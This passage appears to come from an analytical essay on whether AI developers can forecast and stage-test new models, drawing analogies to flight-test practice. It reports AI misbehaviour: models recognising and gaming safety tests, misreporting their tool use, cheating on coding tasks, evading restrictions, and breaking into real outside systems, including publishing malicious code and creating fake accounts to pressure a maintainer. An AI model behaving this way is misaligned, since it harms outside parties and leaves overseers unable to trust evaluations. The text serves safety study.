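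One later result looks more like another narrow jump. METR found that Mythos 5.1 did markedly better than public models in a contest to speed up the training of a small language model. METR considered this consistent with an above-trend gain in certain skills useful for AI research, though it thought the model's training might have targeted similar tasks. The model was still below expert level at open-ended research and conceptual arguments.

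### When AI does the research

Such skills matter because AI models now help to build their successors. With that feedback, ability can stay in step with research effort while the gain between two releases grows several times larger. Large advances like the one behind Mythos Preview would also come more often, and Shah and colleagues tolerate surprises only if they are rare.

Anthropic's warning line for automated research is crossed if the rate of progress doubles and automated research could plausibly explain the doubling. It is also crossed if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. For the first test, the company checks whether overall progress has accelerated. If it hasn't, Anthropic reasons that AI can't be causing an acceleration, and if it has, the company looks for the cause.

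The first half of this reasoning has a gap, because research may be getting harder as people use up the easy improvements, and help from AI could be making up for that. In September, Anthropic called internal use of AI a key factor in maintaining its current rate of progress. The trend could therefore stay straight even as AI does a growing share of the research.

When the overall pace rises, Anthropic has to work out how much of the rise came from AI. It asked technical staff how much more productive Mythos Preview made them than working without AI, and the typical answer was about four times. Anthropic estimated that this made overall progress less than twice as fast, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas at scale. Doubling the pace would take roughly ten times as much uplift.

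A common way to express such a relationship is

m = u^ε

Here u is the increase in researchers' productivity, m is the resulting increase in the rate of progress, and ε measures how strongly progress depends on researchers' output. If doubling the rate of progress requires a 40-fold increase in productivity, ε must be about 0.19, and a fourfold increase speeds up progress by only 30%. The conclusion is sensitive to the value of ε.

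| ε | Progress at 4× productivity | Productivity needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 1.3× | about 40× |
| 0.35 | 1.6× | 7× |
| 0.5 | 2× | 4× |

Using the bottom row of the table, Mythos Preview would already have been at the threshold. Anthropic doesn't publish its estimate of ε, so outsiders can't check how far the model was from the threshold. METR suspects an error in the other direction, and thinks staff may have overstated their productivity gains.

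Early reports were also unreliable. In the first weeks of internal use, Anthropic's staff credited Mythos Preview with several major research contributions. When the company followed up, each turned out to be real but smaller than it had seemed, or different in kind. In some cases, a person had specified the approach and the model had carried it out.

Even a correct measurement would come late, like an airspeed reading taken at the previous test point. The slope up to Mythos Preview reflects any help earlier models gave in building it, but Mythos Preview's own effect on research would appear only in its successors. Anthropic says its other indicators also lag and that it would have difficulty measuring a very recent acceleration. In its August risk report, Anthropic mentioned "early signs of potential acceleration" and was less confident than in earlier reports that the risk was low.

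### Damping and partial scores

Flutter also begins abruptly, but engineers usually get a warning because damping often declines measurably first. In the earlier example, which used invented numbers, damping more than halved while a pilot might have noticed nothing.

The success rate on a whole task is like the condition of the wing, intact or broken, while success at each step is closer to the damping. For example, one of the UK institute's simulated attacks has 32 steps, and testers record how far each attempt gets. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three attempts out of ten. According to *How good is Mythos?*, Opus 4.6 had already completed 28 of the steps in its best attempt. A tester who looked only at completed attacks would have missed this progress, and the ability would have seemed to appear suddenly.

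If the steps were equally hard and independent, a model that got each one right 90% of the time would usually fail all ten attempts at the attack. At about 96%, it would finish three times. Counting only completed attacks would hide this rise of about six percentage points in the success rate per step. A developer that had tracked that rate could reasonably have expected the next model to complete the attack.

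Testers can get a similar warning by repeating a task many times. A model that succeeds 1% of the time will usually fail ten times in a row, but will very probably succeed at least once in 300 attempts. Opus 4.6's two working Firefox exploits in several hundred attempts were such a warning. They showed that the success rate was no longer zero, but not that the next model would be reliable.

Damping is still a much better warning than any of these scores. Flutter begins when damping falls to zero, so engineers can extrapolate from falling measurements to the speed at which that would happen. No equivalent threshold is known for partial scores on a simulated attack. Finishing all 32 steps shows that a model can break into a weakly defended, unmonitored network, but the model may become dangerous in practice before or after it can do that.

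Engineers also know from theory, before they fly, that damping is the quantity to watch, whereas AI testers have to guess which partial skill will turn out to be the missing one. A model may fail at one step of a task for a year while finding every other step easy, until a new method lets it complete the whole task. Its average score over the steps would have been high and flat, and a tester might have mistaken that for stability. For some tasks, nobody has a partial score. Shah and colleagues give the example of writing code, where the usual measure is whether the program passes its tests and there is no straightforward alternative.

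### Choosing smaller steps

Developers can take smaller steps than the ones between finished models. The two versions of Mythos Preview that Epoch AI compared came from different stages of the same model's development, and their cyber abilities clearly differed. Anthropic could have paused at the weaker version, tested it thoroughly, and given it to partners first, which would have divided the jump in exploit development into at least two parts.

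Anthropic did something similar for its general customers, whether or not it meant to. In spring they received Opus 4.7 and 4.8, both on the old trend, while the company already had the stronger Mythos Preview. They got the large step in June with Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. According to figures Epoch AI collected, Opus 4.8 succeeded 17% of the time on a benchmark of complete cyberattacks, and Mythos 5 succeeded 37% of the time. Anthropic relied on its safeguards to keep ordinary users from using most of that added capability.

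Smaller steps would delay a release. METR had ten working days to test Mythos 5.1. If a developer divided a jump worth six months of progress into six parts and gave outside testers the same time with each, the tests alone would take 12 weeks. Each intermediate version would also need its own fine-tuning before anyone could measure it properly. A competitor that tested only its final version, for two weeks, could start selling it ten weeks earlier.

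Releasing models to the public in smaller steps would not make the steps inside the company smaller. A developer whose researchers work faster with its strongest model has a reason to use that model as soon as it exists. If it also delayed internal use, it would slow its own research as well as its sales.

A company can't choose the size of a research advance, but it can try the advance at a smaller scale first. Suppose researchers find a method that improves a model as much as a fourfold increase in training compute would. They could train the next model with a quarter of the usual compute, so that it was about as capable as the current one, and study how the method affected its behaviour before scaling it up. Aircraft engineers do much the same when they fit a new engine and first fly it at speeds they have already cleared. The company would, however, have to pay for a training run that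 it expected to produce a model no better than its current one.

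## Whether anyone can predict what the next model will do

In the flutter example, the team stopped because the measured damping fell too far below the prediction. AI developers forecast the loss of a training run well, but their forecasts of benchmark scores are much less reliable, and they have only recently begun to forecast how a model will behave.

### How flight testers decide that a prediction has failed

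Jurado and McGehee describe a manoeuvre in which the pilot keeps a steady heading while the aircraft slips sideways. A simulator runs during the flight and predicts the sideslip angle. If the measured angle differs from the prediction by more than two degrees, the team may have to stop and review the data before flying the next test point.

No aircraft matches its simulator exactly, and a two-degree difference doesn't by itself show that an aircraft is dangerous. Jurado and McGehee therefore propose asking instead whether the team has already seen this version of the aircraft in simulation.

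To answer it, engineers start before the flight with the curve that describes how strongly the air turns the nose back into line during a sideslip. They shift and rotate the curve by many different amounts, which gives them many slightly different aircraft, and simulate the manoeuvre with each one. Some of these aircraft go out of control. The shifts and rotations that end well make up what Jurado and McGehee call the knowledge envelope. During the flight, the team estimates the real curve from its measurements and looks for the shift and rotation that best turn the predicted curve into the real one:

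t = R(θ)n + b + ε

Here n is a point on the predicted curve, t is the matching point on the measured one, R(θ) is a rotation through the angle θ, b is a shift, and ε is measurement noise. The team continues if θ and b, with their margins of error, lie inside the envelope.

Jurado and McGehee tried this on three simulated flights, all of which broke the two-degree rule. On one, the aircraft was well inside the envelope, so the old rule would have stopped the team unnecessarily. On another, the best estimate was inside the envelope but its margin of error crossed the edge, so the aircraft might have been one of the versions that went out of control. On the last, no shift and rotation fitted the measurements. The engineers had never simulated anything like this aircraft and had no valid prediction for it.

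An AI developer needs to make the same distinction. A ten-point gap between a score and its forecast may be ordinary error, or it may mean that the forecasting method doesn't apply to the new model.

### Training loss

Loss is the quantity that developers forecast best. It follows a power law:

L(C) = L∞ + aC^(−b)

C is training compute, L∞ is the floor that loss approaches, and a and b are constants the developer estimates from small training runs. Three runs with invented results illustrate the method.

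| Compute | Loss | Drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.500 | |
| 10 | 3.089 | 0.411 |
| 100 | 2.762 | 0.327 |

The second drop is about 0.8 times the first. Under a power law, that ratio stays the same for every further tenfold increase, so the developer can subtract the next four drops to forecast a loss of about 2.00 for a run 10,000 times as large as the biggest in the table. But the forecast is sensitive to small measurement errors. If the middle measurement were 0.01 too high, the ratio would be 0.84 and the forecast about 1.87, so developers use many more than three runs.

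The best-known example is in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. Shortly after training began, the company forecast the model's final loss on a body of its own code, using runs with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, and the forecast was very close. Before training finished, it also recorded a forecast of how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, based on runs with at most a thousandth of the compute. As in flight testing, OpenAI recorded a prediction and then compared it with a measurement. It acknowledged in the same report that some other abilities were still hard to predict.

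*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) states that nobody can yet reliably calculate the exponent b from a model's data and design. Engineers could calculate how fast an aircraft's nose would nod from a crude model of its wing and tail, but an AI developer has to train small models of each new design and measure the slope, at modest expense. The larger limitation is that a safety team can infer very little from a correct forecast of loss about whether the model can build a weapon or will lie about its work.

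### Benchmark scores

To forecast a benchmark score, developers often forecast loss first and then convert it with a curve such as

y = a·e^(cx) + b

Here x is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts held-out text, y is the model's score on the task, and the developer fits a, b and c to results from smaller models. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved in this predictable way on only 18 of them. On the rest, scores got worse as loss fell, rose and then fell, scattered widely, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply, like the emergent abilities that surprised researchers in 2022.

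Small changes to an experiment could change the pattern. Scores on a common-sense test followed a clean curve in one set of experiments but rose and fell in another that used a different number of answer choices. Changing the text on which researchers measured loss could reverse which of two training datasets looked better. The models were small by today's standards, and Lourie and colleagues think better methods may overcome some of these problems. For now, a developer can't assume that a forecasting method that worked for one ability will work for another.

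A model's average score across many tasks is easier to predict than its score on a single task, because errors in opposite directions cancel in an average. In *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?*, Owen (2024) forecast scores over a tenfold rise in compute. The average error was about 6 points for a score that combined many tasks and about 18 points for single tasks. Unfortunately, safety teams are usually worried about performance on a single task.

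The size of these errors limits how strict a continuation criterion can be. If errors are normally distributed and average 18 points, a rule that stops the programme after a miss of more than 10 points would stop it about two times in three even when nothing unusual had happened. Staff would soon ignore it. A tolerance of 40 points would cause few false alarms, but a model could go from usually failing a task to usually succeeding without triggering a stop.

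Better forecasting methods would allow a tighter limit. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed curve with a small neural network that learns from many published models how scores tend to develop. The network extrapolates from a model's scores so far and detailed measurements of its loss. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve, and it also worked on model families that were not in its training data. With errors of that size, a tolerance of five points would give a false alarm only about one time in 20. But the network learned from openly available models, and a frontier developer would be applying it to a model stronger than any of them.

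### How often a model will misbehave

The most serious attempt so far to forecast a new model's behaviour comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply, and had the new model write its own. Another AI model then checked the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to deceiving the user about the use of tools. The share of bad replies was the forecast of how often the new model would misbehave in public use.

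The team publicly registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the release. It revised them on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The table gives some of the results as cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Forecast | Observed | Observed ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Sexual content | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2 |
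| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 |
| Emotional reliance | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

"Calculator hacking" means that the model used its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues attribute the large error mainly to differences between the simulation and the real product, not to changes in what users asked. They estimate that a perfect copy of the product would have reduced their largest error to a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation. Still, all the large errors in the table are underestimates, which are more dangerous than overestimates.

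Across several releases, when the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulations correctly predicted whether it had risen or fallen 84% of the time. For prohibited content, they did much better than OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts, which predicted the direction correctly only about half the time.

For GPT-5.4, a simple forecast that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's was about as accurate overall as the simulations, because many rates hardly changed. The simulations were closer for eight of the 11 misbehaviours whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. But nobody knows in advance which rates will change, so a developer can't use the simulations only where they work best.

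The team also forecast that no new kind of misbehaviour would appear in more than about three of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies. At that rate, the sample of roughly 700,000 replies would contain about 20 cases, and the team assumed that its search would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times. The search found none. This forecast is the closest to Jurado and McGehee's question because it tested whether the company's list of known failures still covered the model.

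This method cannot predict rare disasters, and neither can any incident-free record of ordinary use. Long tasks are also difficult to simulate. The team simulated only ChatGPT's next reply, but the long-running model that OpenAI paused in July had spent about an hour getting round its restrictions. To simulate work like that, a developer has to imitate the files, programs and websites the model would have dealt with. In experiments with OpenAI's own coding sessions, a simulator with access to the original session, the code and records of past tool use became realistic enough that another model could no longer tell its sessions from real ones.

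### When a small change in training has a broad effect

All these forecasts need a finished model to question. A forecast made before training would be more useful, because a developer could decide not to create the model. Emergent misalignment shows how hard such a forecast is to make. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. The resulting model predictably wrote insecure code, but it also gave malicious advice and praised the idea of AI enslaving humans when asked about unrelated subjects. On a selected set of questions, it gave such answers about a fifth of the time.

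This was a negligible step in training compute, and a tester could not have foreseen the result by inspecting the code alone. When the researchers changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class, training on the same kind of code didn't produce the wider effect. The assistant's intentions, as implied by the examples, apparently mattered more than the code.

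In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to make such surprises predictable. They trained 17 models on up to 32 small datasets each, and used multiple-choice questions before and after training to measure 16 kinds of failure, such as sycophancy and deception. The task was to estimate from the training data whether a given failure would become significantly more common.

Today's best models were poor at predicting failures when simply asked to. Given one case in which the failure appeared and one in which it didn't, the best model assigned the higher probability to the case with the failure about 65% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Models that forecast their own behaviour did slightly worse than guessing.

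Chen and colleagues got better results by dividing the problem between an AI model and a simple statistical formula. The AI model reads the dataset and judges how consistently it encourages the failure in question and how strongly it encourages misbehaviour of any kind. The formula combines these judgements with how often the failure appears in general and how prone the model being trained was to it beforehand. This forecaster chose correctly 80% of the time. It had learned from 12 weaker models and was tested on five stronger ones and on datasets it hadn't seen, so the test resembled a developer's problem of predicting what a more capable model will do.

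The result is promising but narrow. The training used only about 1,000 examples at a time and no reinforcement learning, which now produces much of a frontier model's behaviour. Wrong answers on a quiz are also a weak proxy for misbehaviour on real tasks. When the researchers used the forecasts to remove harmful examples from training data, models did better on the quiz in most cases, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

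### Whether AI lacks a governing theory

Developers know exactly how training changes a model, because they wrote the rule, and they can record every number inside the model at every moment. Critics of the flight analogy are therefore not quite right, taken literally, when they say that AI has no equivalent of the physics that lets engineers calculate what an aircraft will do. Still, nobody can work out from the rule how the finished model will behave, and Simon and colleagues argue that the obstacle is complexity rather than secrecy.

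Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), two specialists in safety-critical systems, make a stronger version of the criticism in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*. Engineers show that a flight control system meets its specification largely by understanding how it works in every circumstance, which is seldom feasible for something a machine has learned. Bloomfield and Rushby say that no modern aircraft has crashed because this kind of checking failed. The accidents came from hazards that the safety requirements had missed, as when the makers of the Boeing 737 MAX failed to deal with a single faulty sensor. AI developers can't verify a model's behaviour by understanding its workings, and they also can't list the hazards of a general-purpose model without knowing where people will use it.

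Yet Bloomfield and Rushby don't demand a complete theory. Operators can keep a nuclear reactor safe without following every event in the core. They monitor a few temperatures, pressures and flows, and a separate protection system acts if one leaves its range. An AI system might also be safe to operate without anyone understanding it fully. But reactor engineers have a validated model of which measurements matter and where the limits lie, which AI developers lack.

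Empirical patterns, even without a theory to explain them, are a reasonable basis for predicting common failures, but a poor one for ruling out rare and severe failures in a much stronger model. Simon and colleagues point out that scientists found the laws of Boyle, Hooke and Ohm as regularities before anyone could explain them, and that people built aeroplanes largely by trial and error before aerodynamic theory matured. The scaling law for loss is already useful in the same way. But a regularity doesn't show where it will stop holding. A spring stretches in proportion to the load until the load is too great, and an engineer without a theory of materials finds that point by ruining some springs. Developers can do the same with small models, as Chen and colleagues did, but they can't do it safely for a failure that appears only in models strong enough to cause a catastrophe.

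One piece of existing theory gives an idea of what more would look like. Suppose that, near its lowest point, loss depends on a single number x as ½λx², where λ measures how sharply the curve bends. In each step of training, the method called gradient descent subtracts the slope, λx, multiplied by a step size η:

x → x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x

If λ is greater than 2/η, the factor 1 − ηλ is below −1, and x swings from side to side more widely each time. With η = 0.1, the limit for λ is 20. A curve with λ = 15 multiplies x by −0.5 each time, so the swings die away, while one with λ = 25 multiplies it by −1.5. This is much like flutter, with a quantity to watch and a boundary that can be calculated beforehand. In experiments with real networks, λ tends to rise during training until it reaches about 2/η. It then stays near that value because the true loss curve isn't a perfect parabola. Later theory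 explains how the swings push the network back towards flatter regions.

The boundary applies to the stability of training, though, not to whether the finished model will deceive anyone. Simon and colleagues expect a mature theory to describe broad averages and typical cases, and hope it will help put safety work on rigorous foundations. Safety teams are often more concerned with the worst case, which even a successful theory of this kind might not predict.

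Another hope is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called the present lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology" and hopes that researchers will overcome it before models become overwhelmingly powerful. Some of the tools are already useful. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that trains one copy of a model to describe its internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. If the reconstruction is good, the description must have carried much of the information. Anthropic used the method to diagnose worrying behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Like an excellent new instrument in a flight test control room, the method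 shows more of what an existing model is doing, but it doesn't predict what the next one will do.

On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had turned away from its long-term aim of fully explaining neural networks. The team now favours work that can help safety immediately or within six to 18 months, such as monitoring a model's unwritten thoughts and tracing the causes of bad behaviour. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

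These decisions don't show that a full explanation is impossible. Anthropic's team had urgent problems, including real incidents and models whose written reasoning was becoming less informative. Lindsey still wants interpretability to help predict how training will shape a model's alignment, which is the kind of prediction a continuation criterion needs. But developers planning their next few models can't count on having a complete theory in time.

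### What a continuation criterion for AI would contain

A developer can adopt a continuation criterion without a complete theory. It needs a dated forecast, a tolerance, and a consequence that follows automatically if the result falls outside that tolerance. It should also fix how it will measure the result beforehand, as OpenAI did with the instructions for the model that graded replies.

The calculator hacking forecast could have been the basis for a stopping rule. OpenAI expected 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies. Suppose it had released GPT-5.4 to a small group first and agreed to stop if it found three or more cases in the first 20,000 replies. If the forecast had been right and cases were independent, the company would have stopped by chance about one time in 200. At the true rate of 35.2 per 100,000, it would have stopped about 97% of the time. ChatGPT's users produce 20,000 replies very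 quickly, so the check would have taken little time. Calculator hacking is fairly harmless, but the same arithmetic works for any misbehaviour that is common enough to count and that the grader can recognise.

A good criterion would also cover cases where no prediction is valid. Like Jurado and McGehee's simulated aircraft, but on a smaller scale, Chen and colleagues' collection of deliberately flawed models records which changes led to which failures. A developer could check whether a new model behaves like any model in such a collection, and treat the lack of a match as a reason to stop even if the new model's scores look good. Nobody has yet shown that this works for frontier models.

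No major developer appears to publish a forecast, a tolerance and a consequence together, although several have some of the parts.

| Programme | Written forecast | Tolerance | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 study by Williams and colleagues | Rates for 20 misbehaviours | Only for new kinds of misbehaviour | None specified |
| Anthropic's 2023 policy | Abilities, for internal use | None for a wrong forecast | Pause if warning tests trigger before safeguards are ready |
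| Google DeepMind's approach, by Shah and colleagues | When models will reach dangerous thresholds | None for a wrong forecast | Prepare safeguards in time |
| Utah's acne pilot | Over 96% agreement with clinicians in earlier cases | At least 95% agreement | Supervision stays as it is |

The acne pilot comes closest, and it is the least powerful system in the table. Google DeepMind would tie each dangerous threshold to a definite score on its tests, so a forecast could be checked. But a model could stay below every threshold and still be far more capable than the company expected, and the plan would not require the company to stop and find out why.

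OpenAI has done the most difficult part, which is to make estimates before a release and compare them with the outcome afterwards. Williams and colleagues write that the estimates can inform the decision to release a model, but they don't specify how large an error would delay the next release, or who would decide.

Anthropic already publishes forecasts in a suitable form, but they concern its own work rather than its models' behaviour. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records a goal, set in February, to build an automated system that finds ways round the company's safeguards at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic gave itself until 1 January 2027, stated "moderate confidence" that it would succeed, and reported in October that it had. A similar public record for each new model, with expected rates of deception or of attempts to get round restrictions,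 would let outsiders judge how well the company understands what it is building.

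## Whether models behave the same when tested

A continuation criterion compares a forecast with a measurement, so it is useful only if the measurement reflects how the system will behave in service. Unlike an airframe, a capable AI model may well recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may then behave differently.

Recognising a test does no harm by itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 2% of the situations it takes to be real and in 0.5% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 96% of tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is

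0.96 × 0.5% + 0.04 × 2% = 0.56%

The developer would underestimate the real rate by a factor of about 3.6. If the model misbehaved 2% of the time whether or not it recognised a test, the developer would measure the right rate however many tests the model recognised. A safety team therefore needs to know how much recognising a test changes the model's behaviour, but it is much easier to count how often the model recognises one.

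### How testers detect awareness

The simplest way to check whether a model recognizes a test is to read the reasoning it writes before it acts and count how often it mentions one. This misses any awareness the model doesn't write down. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes audits in which the model faced invented situations while a separate tool turned its internal activity into short descriptions. About 83% of the model's turns contained no sign of awareness, 9.4% were ambiguous and 7.6% contained clear signs. In most of the clear cases, the model had not mentioned a test.

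In one audit, the model played the shopping assistant of an illegal marketplace, and a simulated customer asked it to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused and reasoned about nuclear proliferation as if the request were real, while the descriptions of its internal activity mentioned a safety evaluation. It might well have refused a real buyer too, but the audit cannot show whether it would have.

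Testers can also ask the model directly what is happening. Anthropic replayed parts of a long task by Claude Mythos 5, interrupted it with such questions, and found that the answers varied with the wording. The model acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when the researchers presented the question as a private note that the operators would not read. A direct question may also suggest to a model that it is being tested.

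A third method looks for a direction in the model's internal activity. At any moment, that activity is a long list of numbers, h. Testers average it over prompts that describe a situation as a test, which gives m₁, and over matched prompts that don't, which gives m₀. They then calculate

v = m₁ − m₀ and s = h · v

A high score s means the activity resembles what the model produces when someone tells it about a test. Anthropic built such a detector for Mythos Preview and found it somewhat noisy. Its scores agreed only weakly with the descriptions in words, so at least one method was missing awareness or reporting it falsely. A test pilot whose two airspeed indicators disagreed this much would not fly the next test point. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

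### What the current figures count

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own figure for the same model is 43%. The table also shows the results for Mythos Preview.

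| Model and setting | What the testers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2, AISI's test | Cases in which the model considered that it might be in an evaluation | 96% |
| Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's audits | Conversations in which awareness shaped a choice | 43% |
| Mythos Preview, Anthropic's audits | Turns with clear signs of awareness, written or internal | 7.6% |
| Mythos Preview, real programming work | Turns with internal signs of awareness | 0.3% |

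AISI's figure includes cases in which the model raised the possibility that it was being tested, whatever it concluded. For Anthropic's 43%, an AI investigator with tools for reading internal activity reviewed each conversation, and another model scored it from 1 to 10. A conversation counts only if it scores 6 or more, which requires a link between the model's awareness of being tested and a concrete choice. On that measure, awareness rose from 32% for Claude Opus 5 to 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2.

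A high rate during tests should also be compared with the rate in real use, because a model that suspects a test everywhere isn't distinguishing tests from real use. Anthropic made this comparison for Mythos Preview and found internal signs of awareness in seven of about 2,700 turns of real programming work, roughly a twenty-fifth of the rate in its audits. The model could apparently tell the two apart, but most audits involve more serious situations than programming, and Anthropic warns that the rate may be higher in serious real situations. The 96% would be more informative alongside a rate for Mythos 5.2's ordinary work.

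Other developers' models notice tests too. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the research lab Neo Research found evaluation awareness in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. According to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026), this awareness in Chinese models rose from almost none to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

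### Whether awareness changes behaviour

Researchers can measure the effect of awareness by suppressing it. They calculate a direction v as before and subtract a small multiple of it from the model's activity as it works:

h → h − cv

Anthropic did this to an early version of Mythos Preview with three directions, one each for being tested, being monitored, and behaving differently when unobserved. For comparison, it also subtracted irrelevant directions, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving. Suppressing awareness moderately increased misbehaviour, mostly by making the model more willing to help with harmful requests. It had little effect on deception, self-preservation or attempts to gain power. Even then, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 did normally.

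Awareness of being tested had therefore made the audit results look somewhat better than they should have, but it did not explain most of the model's good behaviour. The size of the effect is uncertain because suppressing the model's internal direction for "test" may also make the model less wary in general. Artificial scenarios often involve suspicious requests, and a less wary model will help with more of them.

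The opposite experiment is to tell the model it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the pseudonymous researcher peralice took a programming environment with a tempting way to cheat and added one line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of attempts to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Mowshowitz explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stricter safeguards.

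Fable 5.2 also cheated very little in most of peralice's other traps. But it exploited the flaws in an ordinary programming task, and peralice's impression was that it lied and overclaimed about as much as Opus 5.5. A team that relied on the traps would have concluded that the new model was much more honest. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls the results very tentative. The work tested only one added line, picked from earlier experiments as the most "telling" change to the prompt. The results are still the clearest sign here of a model acting on its knowledge about a test, which its immediate predecessor hardly did.

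OpenAI found a gap in the other direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was supposed to measure did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The gap was largest for the models that most often wrote down a wrong idea of the test's purpose.

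A model might, for instance, push past a warning because it thinks the test is about persistence. Its poor score would then partly reflect a misunderstanding, and it might respect the same warning in a customer's system. So a developer can't assume that every model behaves better in tests than in use and lower all the scores to compensate. cheema objects that Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either direction. The objection is fair, because the 43% figure measures how often awareness mattered but can't be used to correct the results for it.

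### Real systems taken for simulations

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left the models connected.

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model then got into a security company's database.
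- An internal research model checked at length whether the internet it had reached was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It broke into outside accounts, then realised its mistake and stopped.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose name resembled that of the fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task. Anthropic found this case last and has studied it least.

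Testers usually worry that a model will recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use. Here the first two models thought a real setting was a test and behaved badly, and Opus 4.7 made a related mistake about what the exercise allowed.

At first, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models had written that everything was simulated. In September it withdrew that judgement and said it should not have inferred so confidently what Claude believed from what Claude wrote. It now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness. When the researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence separately, the copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion at only 1% of its actions.

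The stated belief also did not seem to control what the model did. When researchers replayed parts of the task with stronger signs that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged the possibility more often but carried on at about the same rate. When told explicitly that the system was live, it always dropped its original plan, though in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to carry the plan out. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the assigned task. It still judged the incidents serious, and in the system card for Mythos 5.1 it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low.

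A separate incident occurred in July during UK AISI tests in which the testers had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

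Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the exercise in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). They found that the model often attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated. This is sound advice, because a model that can reason its way to treating real people as simulated may also misbehave outside simulations.

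Anthropic then tested newer models in a simulated version of its own Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated. Their lower rate may reflect better behaviour or a better ability to recognise simulations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports a similar disagreement between Anthropic and AISI over AISI's incident, about whether newer models behaved better because of training or because of awareness.

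A model that is careless in simulations is dangerous in deployment if it sometimes mistakes real work for a simulation. Even at a rate of seven turns in 2,700, a million turns of ordinary programming would include about 2,600 with signs that the model suspected a test.

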